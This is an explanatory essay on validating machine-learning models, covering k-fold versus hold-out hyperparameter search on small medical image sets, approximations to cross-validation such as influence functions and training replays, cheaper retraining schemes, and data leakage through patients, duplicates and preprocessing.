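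Progressive validation also reveals little about fragility. It follows one training run, with one seed and one sample of text, and measures the average error in predicting text from the training mix. A model can have a low average error and still answer medical questions badly after it is later trained to be an assistant.

### Five folds on small image sets

These arguments against k-fold cross-validation don't apply to a hospital with 300 labelled scans. The hospital has no large test set or unlimited supply of new data, and training a small network on 300 images takes minutes. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) tested whether cross-validation is worth running in such cases.

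The experiment compared ways of scoring candidate settings. A fixed hold-out used the same 80/20 split for every trial, whereas a reshuffled hold-out drew a new 80/20 split for each one. Five-fold cross-validation scored each trial by its average over the same five folds. After the search, models were retrained on all the development images using the best settings from each method, then scored on a large separate test set.

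Buturović used three datasets. The first contained chest radiographs, 23% of them showing pneumonia, with 21,348 test images. The second contained images of skin lesions, 19.5% malignant or premalignant, with 2,003 test images and with all images of a lesion kept on the same side of each split. For both, Buturović drew development sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images. The third was Tiny ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 200 classes, with development sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images and 10,000 test images. The network was ResNet-18, a small image classifier already trained on ImageNet. Buturović repeated the chest experiment with a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

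Each search covered ten settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, and ran 50 trials on the medical sets and 30 on Tiny ImageNet. Each condition had 25 repetitions on the medical sets (five samples of images, each with five seeds) and 15 on Tiny ImageNet.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The main outcome was the estimation error, the absolute difference between the winner's validation AUROC and the retrained model's test AUROC. The table shows how much lower this error was with five-fold cross-validation than with each kind of hold-out.

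| Images | Chest, ResNet-18: fixed / reshuffled | Skin, ResNet-18: fixed / reshuffled | Chest, transformer: fixed / reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 / 0.150 | 0.109 / 0.106 | 0.109 / 0.130 |
| 300 | 0.030 / 0.080 | 0.041 / 0.072 | 0.042 / 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 / 0.041 | 0.023 / 0.037 | 0.017 / 0.039 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 / 0.025 | 0.017 / 0.017 | 0.011 / 0.024 |

Cross-validation had a lower error than the hold-out in all 24 comparisons, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. On chest radiographs with ResNet-18, the error with five folds was 0.116 lower than with the fixed hold-out at 100 images (95% interval 0.081 to 0.152), but only 0.012 lower at 3,000 (0.007 to 0.018). After a strict correction for the 24 comparisons, all 12 intervals against the reshuffled hold-out and 8 of the 12 against the fixed one excluded zero.

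The size of the validation set probably explains most of this. With 100 chest images, a hold-out set has 20, about five of which show pneumonia. If a network ranks just one of those five below every healthy image, its AUROC drops by 0.2. When scores are this noisy, the best of 50 is mostly the result of luck. Five-fold cross-validation uses all 100 images for validation, including about 23 that show pneumonia.

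The better estimates rarely came with better models. Five-fold cross-validation raised ResNet-18's test AUROC over the fixed hold-out by 0.051 with 100 chest images, by 0.012 with 300, and by at most 0.005 with 1,000 or more. On skin lesions, test AUROC differed by at most 0.009 between methods at any dataset size, although their estimation errors differed widely. The main benefit of the folds is therefore a more accurate performance estimate. This matters a lot to a team that has no test set and must decide whether a classifier is ready for a trial, but much less to a team that can test the final model on 20,000 new images.

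The choice of method made almost no difference on Tiny ImageNet. No two methods differed by more than 0.003 in estimation error or 0.002 in test AUROC. Accuracy at naming the exact class was 0.617 for both hold-outs and 0.622 for five folds with 10,000 images. This was an easy case for the hold-out, because the smallest set had 2,000 images and the network had already trained on similar photographs from ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that a hold-out would be reliable with 100 everyday photographs.

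The comparison gave each method the same number of trials but not the same amount of computing. Each medical search needed 250 fits with five-fold cross-validation and 50 with a hold-out, which accounts for the difference between the roughly 201 and 41 full runs worked out above. With the same computing, the hold-out search could have run 250 trials, but choosing the best of 250 scores on 20 images would probably have made its estimate worse. A more interesting alternative, which Buturović did not test, would be to search with a hold-out and then cross-validate only the winner. That would take about 45 full runs, but the score would still be somewhat optimistic because the winner would have been chosen on a fifth of the same images. All 1,035 final models and their searches ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card over several weeks.

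### Reshuffled hold-outs

A reshuffled hold-out uses a new split for each trial in a hyperparameter search, in an attempt to get some of the benefit of folds with the compute of a single split. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, argue that a fixed split can bias the whole search. If the validation examples favor a poor region of settings, every trial in that region scores well and every trial near the true optimum scores badly. When the split changes with each trial, at least some of the good settings should be tested on examples that don't put them at a disadvantage.

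Nagler and colleagues work out how reshuffling affects the noise in large samples. If a hold-out validates on a share α of the data, its variance is 1/α times that of k-fold cross-validation, or five times for an 80/20 split. Reshuffling doesn't change that variance, but it multiplies the correlation between the errors of different settings by α. This can make settings harder to compare, because only the errors they share cancel out. In simulations, reshuffling helped when many settings were almost equally good and their errors were already weakly correlated, but it did harm when the errors were strongly correlated. In realistic searches, they report, a reshuffled hold-out often found settings about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation.

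In Buturović's experiment, reshuffling gave a higher estimation error than the fixed hold-out in 11 of the 12 medical conditions, and in six of them the 95% interval excluded zero. This is compatible with the findings of Nagler and colleagues, which concern the quality of the chosen settings rather than the accuracy of the winning score. Suppose 50 settings are equally good, each score has noise with standard deviation s, and errors on a shared split have a correlation of 0.9. The best of the 50 scores will be too high by about 0.7s on average. If reshuffling lowers the correlation to 0.18, the excess rises to about 2s, because each setting is now scored on its own split, which may be an easy one. After reshuffling, the winning score can still be used to choose settings, but performance should be measured on other data.

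### Where folds remain affordable

Medical datasets are often small, and the networks trained on them are often small enough to retrain. The ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a standard benchmark for outlining structures in scans, have between 30 and 750 cases each. Holding out a fifth of 30 cases gives a test set of only six patients. Five-fold training is established practice in this field, partly because nnU-Net uses it by default.

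Benchmarks for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) also use folds. OpenML, a public repository, provides ready-made ten-fold splits for its standard suite of 72 classification tasks. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that, among the most used fifth of OpenML's datasets, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. At that size, most methods train in seconds or minutes.

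Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a small dataset, can take nearly as little compute. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, on samples of about 1,000 restaurant and shop reviews. A thousand runs took about nine hours on H100 processors, or roughly half a minute each, so five folds would take under three minutes. Even for Olmo 3, turning the 32-billion-weight base model into an instruction-following assistant took only 7,128 GPU-hours. Five folds of that stage would take about 28,500 GPU-hours, less than 3% of the compute used for pretraining.

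Cross-validation takes much more computing when the addition to a finished model is larger. *Apertus 1.5 (2026)* puts the continued pretraining of the two Apertus models at about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with 5 gigawatt-hours for the original run. Five folds, each trained on four-fifths of the data, would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours before the final refit. In all these cases the folds test only the added stage. If the base model read some of the held-out examples during its pretraining, removing them from the fine-tuning data does not make them new to the model.

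Cross-validation takes the least compute when the model being tested is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a large network's internal activity. The network processes each example once, and the engineer stores the results. Each fold then refits only the probe's few thousand coefficients, so even 100 splits run quickly on a laptop. Because the network is never retrained, the folds measure only the probe's fragility.

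The computation required cannot fully explain why cross-validation is so rarely used. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, published between 2010 and 2023, in which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation. Many of those studies must have had datasets and models small enough to make it practical.

### When further splits stop helping

A team with enough compute for five splits may have enough for twenty. Eve and colleagues measured how much the extra splits help. They drew repeated random 80/20 splits and worked out how much larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score, a factor they call the sample gain. For this they needed each network's true performance, which they got by testing on hundreds of thousands of spare examples from two large public datasets.

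A common rule of thumb has the gain level off quickly. If any two models made the same errors on the examples they both tested, the gain from K splits would be K/(1 + 0.2(K − 1)), which is 2.8 for five splits, 4.2 for twenty, and never more than 5. The networks did better than this:

| Network and task | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet101, 400 tissue images | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
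| MobileNetV2, 400 tissue images | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| BERT, 1,000 reviews | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 1,000 reviews | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1,000 reviews | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7 for WideResNet101 at twenty splits, and simulations suggest that the method overstates the gain by 3 to 14%. But the pattern is consistent. Two networks trained on mostly the same images still make different mistakes, and averaging over more networks removes some of that noise. Nagler and colleagues' large-sample analysis treats this influence of the training data as negligible, so it gives the same gains as the rule of thumb.

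An engineer can estimate early on whether to continue. After three splits, compare the losses of each pair of models on the examples that both held out, take the average correlation, and multiply it by the share of data held out. Eve and colleagues call the result the redundancy, ω, and the gain is approximately

```
K / (1 + (K − 1)·ω)
```

Doubling the splits from 10 to 20 raises the gain from 3.6 to 4.2 when ω = 0.2, which is hardly worth ten more training runs, but from 6.9 to 10.3 when ω = 0.05. Across 36 combinations of network, sample size and metric on the tissue images, the lower the redundancy was after three splits, the larger the gain tended to be (rank correlation −0.90).

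Deep networks are more commonly rerun with new seeds on one fixed split, which helps less than the same number of runs on new splits. Changing the seed cannot correct for an unrepresentative test set. In a simulation with 100 training examples, twenty runs of a small neural network had a gain of 6.7 with new splits and 2.1 with new seeds.

A gain of 11 reflects only how closely the scores match the true performance of the networks trained in that study, so it is not the same as having 11 times as many patients. Training on another sample of data would have produced different networks, and Eve and colleagues deliberately subtracted this separate source of uncertainty.

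Extra splits can also expose fragility that one split usually misses. With 3,000 reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most individual splits, but its training occasionally failed badly enough to pull its average slightly below BERT's. BERT came out ahead in 24% of repetitions with a single split and in 56% with the average over twenty splits, so even twenty splits identified the model with the better average only slightly more often than chance. For someone who plans to train once and use the result, knowing that some runs fail is probably more useful than knowing which model has the better average.

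## Can the results of the folds be estimated without retraining?

For linear regression, an analyst can work out every leave-one-out error from a single fit. The calculation uses two numbers for each example. The residual is the true answer minus the fitted one. The leverage, h, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the fitted answer moves when the example's true answer moves by one unit. The exact error that a formula fitted without example i would make on it is

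```
leave-one-out residual = residualᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)
```

Fitting y = θx by least squares to four examples with inputs x = 1, 2, 2 and 4 and answers y = 3, 3, 2 and 3 gives θ = Σxy/Σx² = 25/25 = 1. The leverage of each example is x²/25.

| Input | Answer | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
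| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.64 | −2.78 |

Refitting confirms the last row. Without the fourth example, θ is 13/9 = 1.44, so the formula predicts 5.78 where the answer is 3. The fourth example has a smaller residual than the first but a larger leave-one-out error, because including it in the fit moved the line towards it. The mean squared error is 1.5 on the training data and 3.37 with leave-one-out.

A matrix version of the formula gives the exact errors for a whole fold, so k-fold cross-validation of a linear model, such as a probe fitted by least squares to a network's stored activity, needs no refitting. No exact formula exists for the network itself, so its fold errors can only be approximated without retraining.

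### The influence function and the Newton step

Suppose training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise a total loss F, which is the sum of the losses ℓ on the individual examples plus any penalty. Now take away a share ε of example i's weight in that sum. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

```
∇F(θ(ε)) − ε·∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0
```

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

```
dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)
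```

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂. This derivative is the influence function. Removing the example entirely means ε = 1, so the estimated weights are θ̂ + H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

The Newton step also starts at θ̂ but uses the curvature of the loss without the example, with Hᵢ for the example's own share of the Hessian:

```
influence function:   θ̂ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)
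Newton step:          θ̂ + (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)
```

For the fourth example above (with half the squared error as the loss), the gradient is 4, the full curvature is 25 and the curvature without the example is 9. The influence function moves θ from 1 to 1.16. The Newton step moves it to 1.44, which matches retraining because the loss is quadratic. In linear regression, the influence function multiplies the residual by 1 + h instead of dividing it by 1 − h, so its estimate of the leave-one-out error is at most twice the training error, however large the true leave-one-out error is.

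The influence estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for each example, but the actual effect of removing the group often differs from the sum of the individual effects. Removing the third example alone leaves θ at 1, and removing the fourth alone raises it to 1.44. Removing both raises it to 1.8, because the third example lowers θ when the fourth is absent. This matters more for k-fold than for leave-one-out because a fold is a large group.

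Averaging the influence estimates over all the examples gives a classical formula for the gap between training loss and test loss, Takeuchi's information criterion:

```
estimated test loss = training loss + (1/n) · Tr( H⁻¹C )
```

Here H is the average Hessian per example, C is the average over examples of the gradient times its transpose, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model is correctly specified, H equals C and the trace is the number of parameters. In the four-point example, the criterion raises the estimate of the mean squared error from 1.5 to 1.98, well below the true value of 3.37.

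### Why deep networks break these formulas

Both formulas assume that θ̂ is a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse and that the removal is a small change. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Engineers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss around the final weights is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. If the loss is flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse.

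In *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees*, Stephenson and Broderick (2020) note that the Hessian may not have an inverse when there are at least as many parameters as examples. If the inverse exists, computing it takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. For a network with 10 million weights, storing the Hessian alone would take 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

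The approximations are also less accurate for models with many parameters. Stephenson and Broderick simulated logistic regressions with 500 to 5,000 examples, and both approximations had much larger errors when the number of features was a tenth of the number of examples than when there were only two features. They point out that people need cross-validation most for models with many parameters. For models with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, they found that applying the formulas only to the remaining coefficients works well. An ordinary deep network has few weights that are exactly zero, so this would exclude few of them.

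*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites two earlier papers for the finding that influence-function estimates for deep networks correlate only moderately with what happens after retraining: *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi (2021), and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, by Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022). Sindlinger and colleagues report that Bae's group also showed that the usual repairs change what the formula estimates. One common repair, damping, adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse exists, but the result no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

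More recently, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the effect of removing one example is well defined. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks. The effect of one example can easily be too small to detect against the variation between runs. Suppose removing it raises the loss on a test image by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the rise to be twice its standard error.

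Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to estimate how removing training examples changes the whole distribution of predictions across training runs. In a small regression problem, removing the example that most affected this distribution made predictions vary far more between runs but barely shifted their average, which a different example affected most. An ordinary influence score does not detect this form of fragility. They also prove, without assuming a convex loss, that influence functions approximate the effect of differentiating through a long training run. This may explain why the functions sometimes work on networks that violate the textbook assumptions.

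### Estimates made during training

One way to handle training that stops before a minimum is to derive an estimate that applies at any training step. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this by treating training as Bayesian updating. In Bayesian statistics, the distribution over a model's parameters is the product of a prior and one factor for each example, so dividing by an example's factor removes that example. For a large family of distributions, including the normal, this means subtracting the factor's parameters from those of the distribution.

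Common optimisers such as Adam can be read as approximate versions of this updating, with a normal distribution around the current weights. Nickl and colleagues carry the subtraction over to them:

```
change in the distribution's parameters ≈ ρ · Σ (removed examples j) g̃ⱼ
```

The factor ρ is a learning rate, often set to 1, and g̃ⱼ is the natural gradient of example j, meaning its gradient rescaled by the geometry of the distribution. For normal distributions, the model is most sensitive to an example when both its prediction error and its prediction variance are high. In linear regression the estimate is exact. The variance for the fourth example above, computed without that example, is 16/9, or about 1.78. Multiplying this by the error of 1 gives the rise in the prediction, from 4 to 5.78.

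Nickl and colleagues tried the method on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. During training, the leave-one-out score, estimated from the training data alone, showed similar trends to the test loss. This could help an engineer without a validation set decide when to stop training. But similar trends are weaker evidence than matching values. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly is also a hard case for the method, because its errors are close to zero and the product of error and variance depends heavily on getting the variance right.

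Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, instead follow an estimate of each leave-one-out model alongside the real training run. If θ is the current weight vector of the real run and θ̃ᵢ is the estimated one without example i, each step of gradient descent updates the estimate by

```
θ̃ᵢ ← θ̃ᵢ − α · [ ∇F₋ᵢ(θ) + ∇²F₋ᵢ(θ)·(θ̃ᵢ − θ) ]
```

where α is the learning rate and F₋ᵢ is the loss without the example. The bracket approximates the gradient at θ̃ᵢ from the gradient and curvature at θ, where most of the calculation is the same for all n estimates. In a simulated logistic regression with 1,000 examples, the estimate was accurate from the early steps onwards. The influence function and the Newton step were far off early in ordinary gradient descent, and still inaccurate after 1,000 steps when each step used a random batch of 400 examples.

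The method saves time only if there are many more examples than weights. Each step takes on the order of np² operations for n examples and p weights, compared with n²p for exact leave-one-out. With 50,000 images and 10 million weights, the approximation would need about 200 times as much computation as the retraining it replaces.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested Takeuchi's criterion on more than 5,000 networks, which they trained with 12 architectures on four datasets. The largest network had about 134 million weights. They had to approximate the matrices, because computing the criterion exactly would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small network, ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. The criterion correlated well with the gap between training and validation loss only near the neural tangent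 kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights hardly need to move and its output changes almost linearly with them. The correlation disappeared outside this regime, where training substantially changes the features that the network uses.

Naganuma and colleagues did find the criterion useful in hyperparameter searches, where it was less likely than the validation loss to stop promising trials too early. A rough ranking is enough for such a search, but a substitute for the fold scores would have to estimate the size of the error accurately.

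### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the Hessian of the finished network altogether. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight of 1 and asks how a chosen loss of the final network would respond if that weight changed slightly. The whole training run is a long chain of small calculations, so the chain rule can in principle give an exact answer:

1. Train the network once, with the seed fixed, and keep enough information to recover the state at every step.
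2. Compute the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back through the updates one by one. At each update, record how much each example in the batch contributed, and carry the gradient back to the previous state.
4. Add up the contributions for each example.

One such backward pass, or replay, gives the influence of every training example on one loss. To predict the loss without a group of examples in training, the engineer subtracts their influences from the original loss.

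Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on test examples. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

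These results depend on a fixed seed and smooth training. Because the seed is fixed, the prediction is about how one particular run would have changed. Averaging over several seeds would describe the learning procedure, but each seed needs its own replay. Training is smooth if a small change in the example weights causes only a small change in the gradient, and many standard training routines are not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary steps usually fix this, but the replay then ignores the influence of any data used in those steps.

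Influence scores can also overflow on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at every backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the influence scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but their correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 were indistinguishable from chance.

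Replays over short stretches of the same kind of training worked well, with median correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 in four 100-step windows of the larger model's training. However, changing the seed, batch size or optimiser produced a ranking of individual text blocks that correlated at most 0.09 with the original. An engineer therefore can't use one run's scores to tell which blocks matter to the learning procedure in general.

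### Replays compared with k retrainings

K-fold cross-validation asks what the loss on each fold would be if that fold had been missing from training. A replay can start from the average loss on a fold, so each fold needs one replay rather than one per example. Yet the folds can't share a replay, because each prediction concerns a different loss. Ilyas and Engstrom put the cost of a replay at 3 to 5 times that of training the network, which leads to the following totals in full training runs:

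| Scheme | Exact retraining, with a final refit | One replay per held-out part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 folds | 5 | 15–25 |
| 10 folds | 10 | 30–50 |
| Leave-one-out, 50,000 examples | 50,000 | 150,000–250,000 |

Replays take more compute than the retraining they would replace, however many folds are used. This is because each replay produces the influence of all the training examples on one loss, while cross-validation uses only the influences of the examples in one fold.

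The approximation also gets worse as more data is removed, and a fold is 10 to 20% of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom report weaker correlations when they removed 20%. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the ResNet-9 test over ten seeds and found an average correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short texts, the correlation stayed above 0.99 at both levels, but repeating such a small fine-tuning run takes so little compute that the engineer could run the folds instead.

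Even a perfect rank correlation would only partly answer the question. The tests compare subsets of equal size, so they show whether a method can rank removals by the harm they do. They provide little information about how much worse every network performs when trained on 20% less data, which is part of what a fold score measures.

A more basic difficulty is that cross-validation needs the loss on the removed examples, whereas the published tests measured the loss on separate test examples. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the loss on a training example and the gradient of that loss are both close to zero. The replay starts from that gradient and multiplies everything by it, so it predicts that removing the example will hardly change its loss, even though the real loss may rise a lot. Starting from the network's raw output instead of its loss would avoid the near-zero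 gradient, but the error from removing so many examples at once would remain.

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many losses. Differentiation is linear, so one replay can handle any weighted sum of losses, and their method reconstructs the separate influences from a small number of well-chosen sums. Each replay also needs an extra forward pass through the derivatives of training. On CIFAR-10, with 50 replays for 500 test images, the correlation was 0.34 with 1% of the data removed and 0.27 with 5% removed. With 100 replays, it rose to 0.45 and 0.37. These correlations were higher than those of the other methods they tried with the same amount of computation, but far below those of the exact version. The method doesn't help with five folds, because a single replay takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs, while running all the folds takes as much as four.

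Replays save much more compute when there is one loss and many possible removals. An engineer who wants to know how fragile a network is to its training sample could replay the average loss on a held-out set once, then predict the effect of 1,000 different random removals of 1% of the data. Retraining for each removal would take as much compute as 990 full runs, instead of 3 to 5. The same scores suggest which 1% of the data would raise the loss most if removed. That removal is far from random, so the published correlations don't cover it, but the engineer can check the prediction by retraining once without that data.

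### Cheaper ways to retrain

Since the estimates are either unreliable or take more computation than running the folds, most teams that want to save computation are better off doing less retraining. The simplest way is to run only some of the folds. If the engineer chooses them at random beforehand, their average score is an unbiased estimate of the full result, whereas stopping as soon as the scores look good would bias it upwards. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 0.90, running three folds out of ten takes as much computation as 2.7 full training runs instead of 9, and the standard error from sampling test examples rises from 0.0095 to 0.017.

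Sampling works much less well with leave-one-out. Stephenson and Broderick found that, within a fixed time budget, estimates from a random selection of leave-one-out fits varied so much that their error was often several orders of magnitude larger than that of the approximation they preferred. Each fit tests only one example, so 100 fits provide about as much test data as one fold of a ten-fold split of 1,000 examples, but take roughly 100 times as much computation.

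Engineers can also reduce training by using the overlap between training sets. In *Fast Cross-Validation for Incremental Learning*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2015) arrange the training as a tree. With four parts A, B, C and D, the engineer trains a model on C and D and saves a copy. One copy continues on B and is tested on A, and the other continues on A and is tested on B. A second model starts on A and B and branches in the same way to test C and D, so no model is tested on a part it trained on. This takes two full runs instead of three. By the same counting, five folds take 2.4 instead of 4 and ten folds take 3.4 instead of 9, because the amount of training grows with the logarithm of the number of folds.

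The tree gives nearly the same score as ordinary k-fold only if the learning procedure performs about equally well when the data arrive in instalments, a property Joulani and colleagues call incremental stability. This stability is doubtful for a network that normally makes 30 shuffled passes through all its data, because training on C and D and then on B alone may make it forget some of what it learned from C and D. Single-pass training suits the tree better, provided the learning rate follows the same schedule in every branch. Because the branches share their early training, the spread of the fold scores would also understate the variation between independent runs.

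Warm-starting each fold from the network trained on all the data, then training a little longer without the fold, saves time but leaks information, because the network has already learned from the held-out examples. If the loss is convex with a single minimum, training to convergence removes the leak, but in a deep network it may never disappear. If the network fits every training example perfectly, the gradient on the remaining examples is close to zero, the weights hardly move, and the score on the held-out fold stays near 100%. Starting each fold from the previous fold's network has the same defect, because that network was trained on the examples that are now held out. A warm start is safe when the starting network was not trained on the fold, as in the tree or with a model pretrained on other data.

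The last option is to run the folds on a smaller proxy network or with shorter training. If the proxy needs a tenth of the compute, five folds together take 0.4 of the compute of a full run. These folds can reveal faults in the data, such as a fold full of mislabelled images, but the proxy's accuracy and its sensitivity to particular examples may not carry over to the large network. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, even runs of the same model disagreed about individual blocks of text, though they agreed about which broad types of data the model was most sensitive to. A proxy is therefore probably more trustworthy about large groups of examples than about single ones. Running one or two of the folds at full size shows whether the proxy's scores are close to those of the real network.

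## When is a held-out score wrong even for data of the same kind?

A held-out score describes performance on new data from the same source only if the held-out examples played no part in building the model. Information about them can leak in when the training data contains copies of them or other images of the same patients, or when an engineer keeps checking the test score and adjusting the network. The resulting error can be many times larger than the standard error, and more folds do not reduce it if every fold has the same fault.

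### Leakage through patients, duplicates and preprocessing

Leakage occurs when information about the held-out examples reaches the model through training or selection. In medical imaging it often happens because each patient contributes several images. Suppose each patient has ten, and an engineer shuffles all the images and puts 80% of them in the training set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other nine images are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The network has therefore almost certainly trained on images of the same patient, and it can classify the test image correctly by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

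Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021). They trained three image networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using two-dimensional slices of brain scans. They ran five-fold nested cross-validation twice, once with the slices shuffled freely and once with all of a person's slices in the same fold. The table gives the range of test accuracies across the three networks.

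| People in the dataset | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200, true diagnoses | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| 34, true diagnoses | 54–57% | about 99% |
| 200, random diagnoses | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, so nothing in the scans could predict it for a new person. The networks could reach 95% only because they had trained on other slices from the same people. Yagis and colleagues concede that the networks also overfitted heavily, and better training might have narrowed the gap by raising the scores in the split by person.

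An engineer can check any dataset for this kind of leak by giving each patient a random label, retraining once, and seeing whether the test accuracy stays near chance. All of a patient's images must get the same label, because shuffling labels image by image would break the link between patient and label and hide the leak.

Duplicates usually do less damage, because they affect only part of the test set. If a fraction d of the test images have near-copies in the training set, the network gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the other images is a, then the score is too high by

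```
d × (1 − a)
```

*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, have near-duplicates in the training set. If a network's accuracy is 0.80 on the other CIFAR-100 test images, these near-duplicates inflate its overall score by at most 0.02. Similarly, removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a paper on large pretrained image networks.

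Preprocessing leaks information from the test set into training when the analyst does it before splitting the data. For example, a study might have 50 patients with 5,000 measurements each, none related to their disease. About 250 of the measurements will correlate with the diagnosis by chance at the usual 5% significance level. If the analyst picks those 250 using all 50 patients before splitting the data, they will correlate with the diagnosis in the test patients too, so a model with no predictive value appears to work.

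Some kinds of preprocessing before the split affect the held-out score much less than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran the same analysis with and without leakage on eight small datasets. Selecting features before the split raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, and copying a fifth of the test examples into the training set raised it by 0.015. Rescaling the features or filling in missing values before the split changed it by about 0.001 or less. These last two steps use the test inputs but not their labels, which probably explains their smaller effect.

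The largest effect, 0.024, came from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of the examples in it. If the analyst computes the averages before splitting the data, a test example's own label makes up about 1/c of its encoded value, where c is the number of examples in the category. For logistic regression, the inflation was 0.059 with about two examples per category and 0.006 with fifty. Sharma did not test neural networks, but random forests gained about four times as much from duplicates as logistic regression did, so a deep network that can memorise single examples would probably gain a lot too.

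The remedy for all these leaks is to split the data first, by patient or document where examples come in groups, and to fit every preprocessing step on the training part alone. In cross-validation, each preprocessing step has to be fitted again on the training part of each split.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers from 17 scientific fields that reported leakage in their field's literature, affecting 294 studies in total. By May 2024 the running list on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. Both figures count only known cases, so they are lower bounds and don't give the share of studies with leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan also redid several studies that claimed complex models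 were much better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain and found leakage in about 65% of them. The median best reported accuracy was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without. Because those papers also differ in other ways, Racz and Csukly tested the effect directly on three public datasets. When they split the recordings by person instead of by five-second segment, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 86% to 58% on one dataset and from 80% to 68% on another. On the third it fell from 85% to 81%, which could be chance. Splitting by segment can therefore inflate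 accuracy by anything from a few points to nearly thirty, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct a published score.

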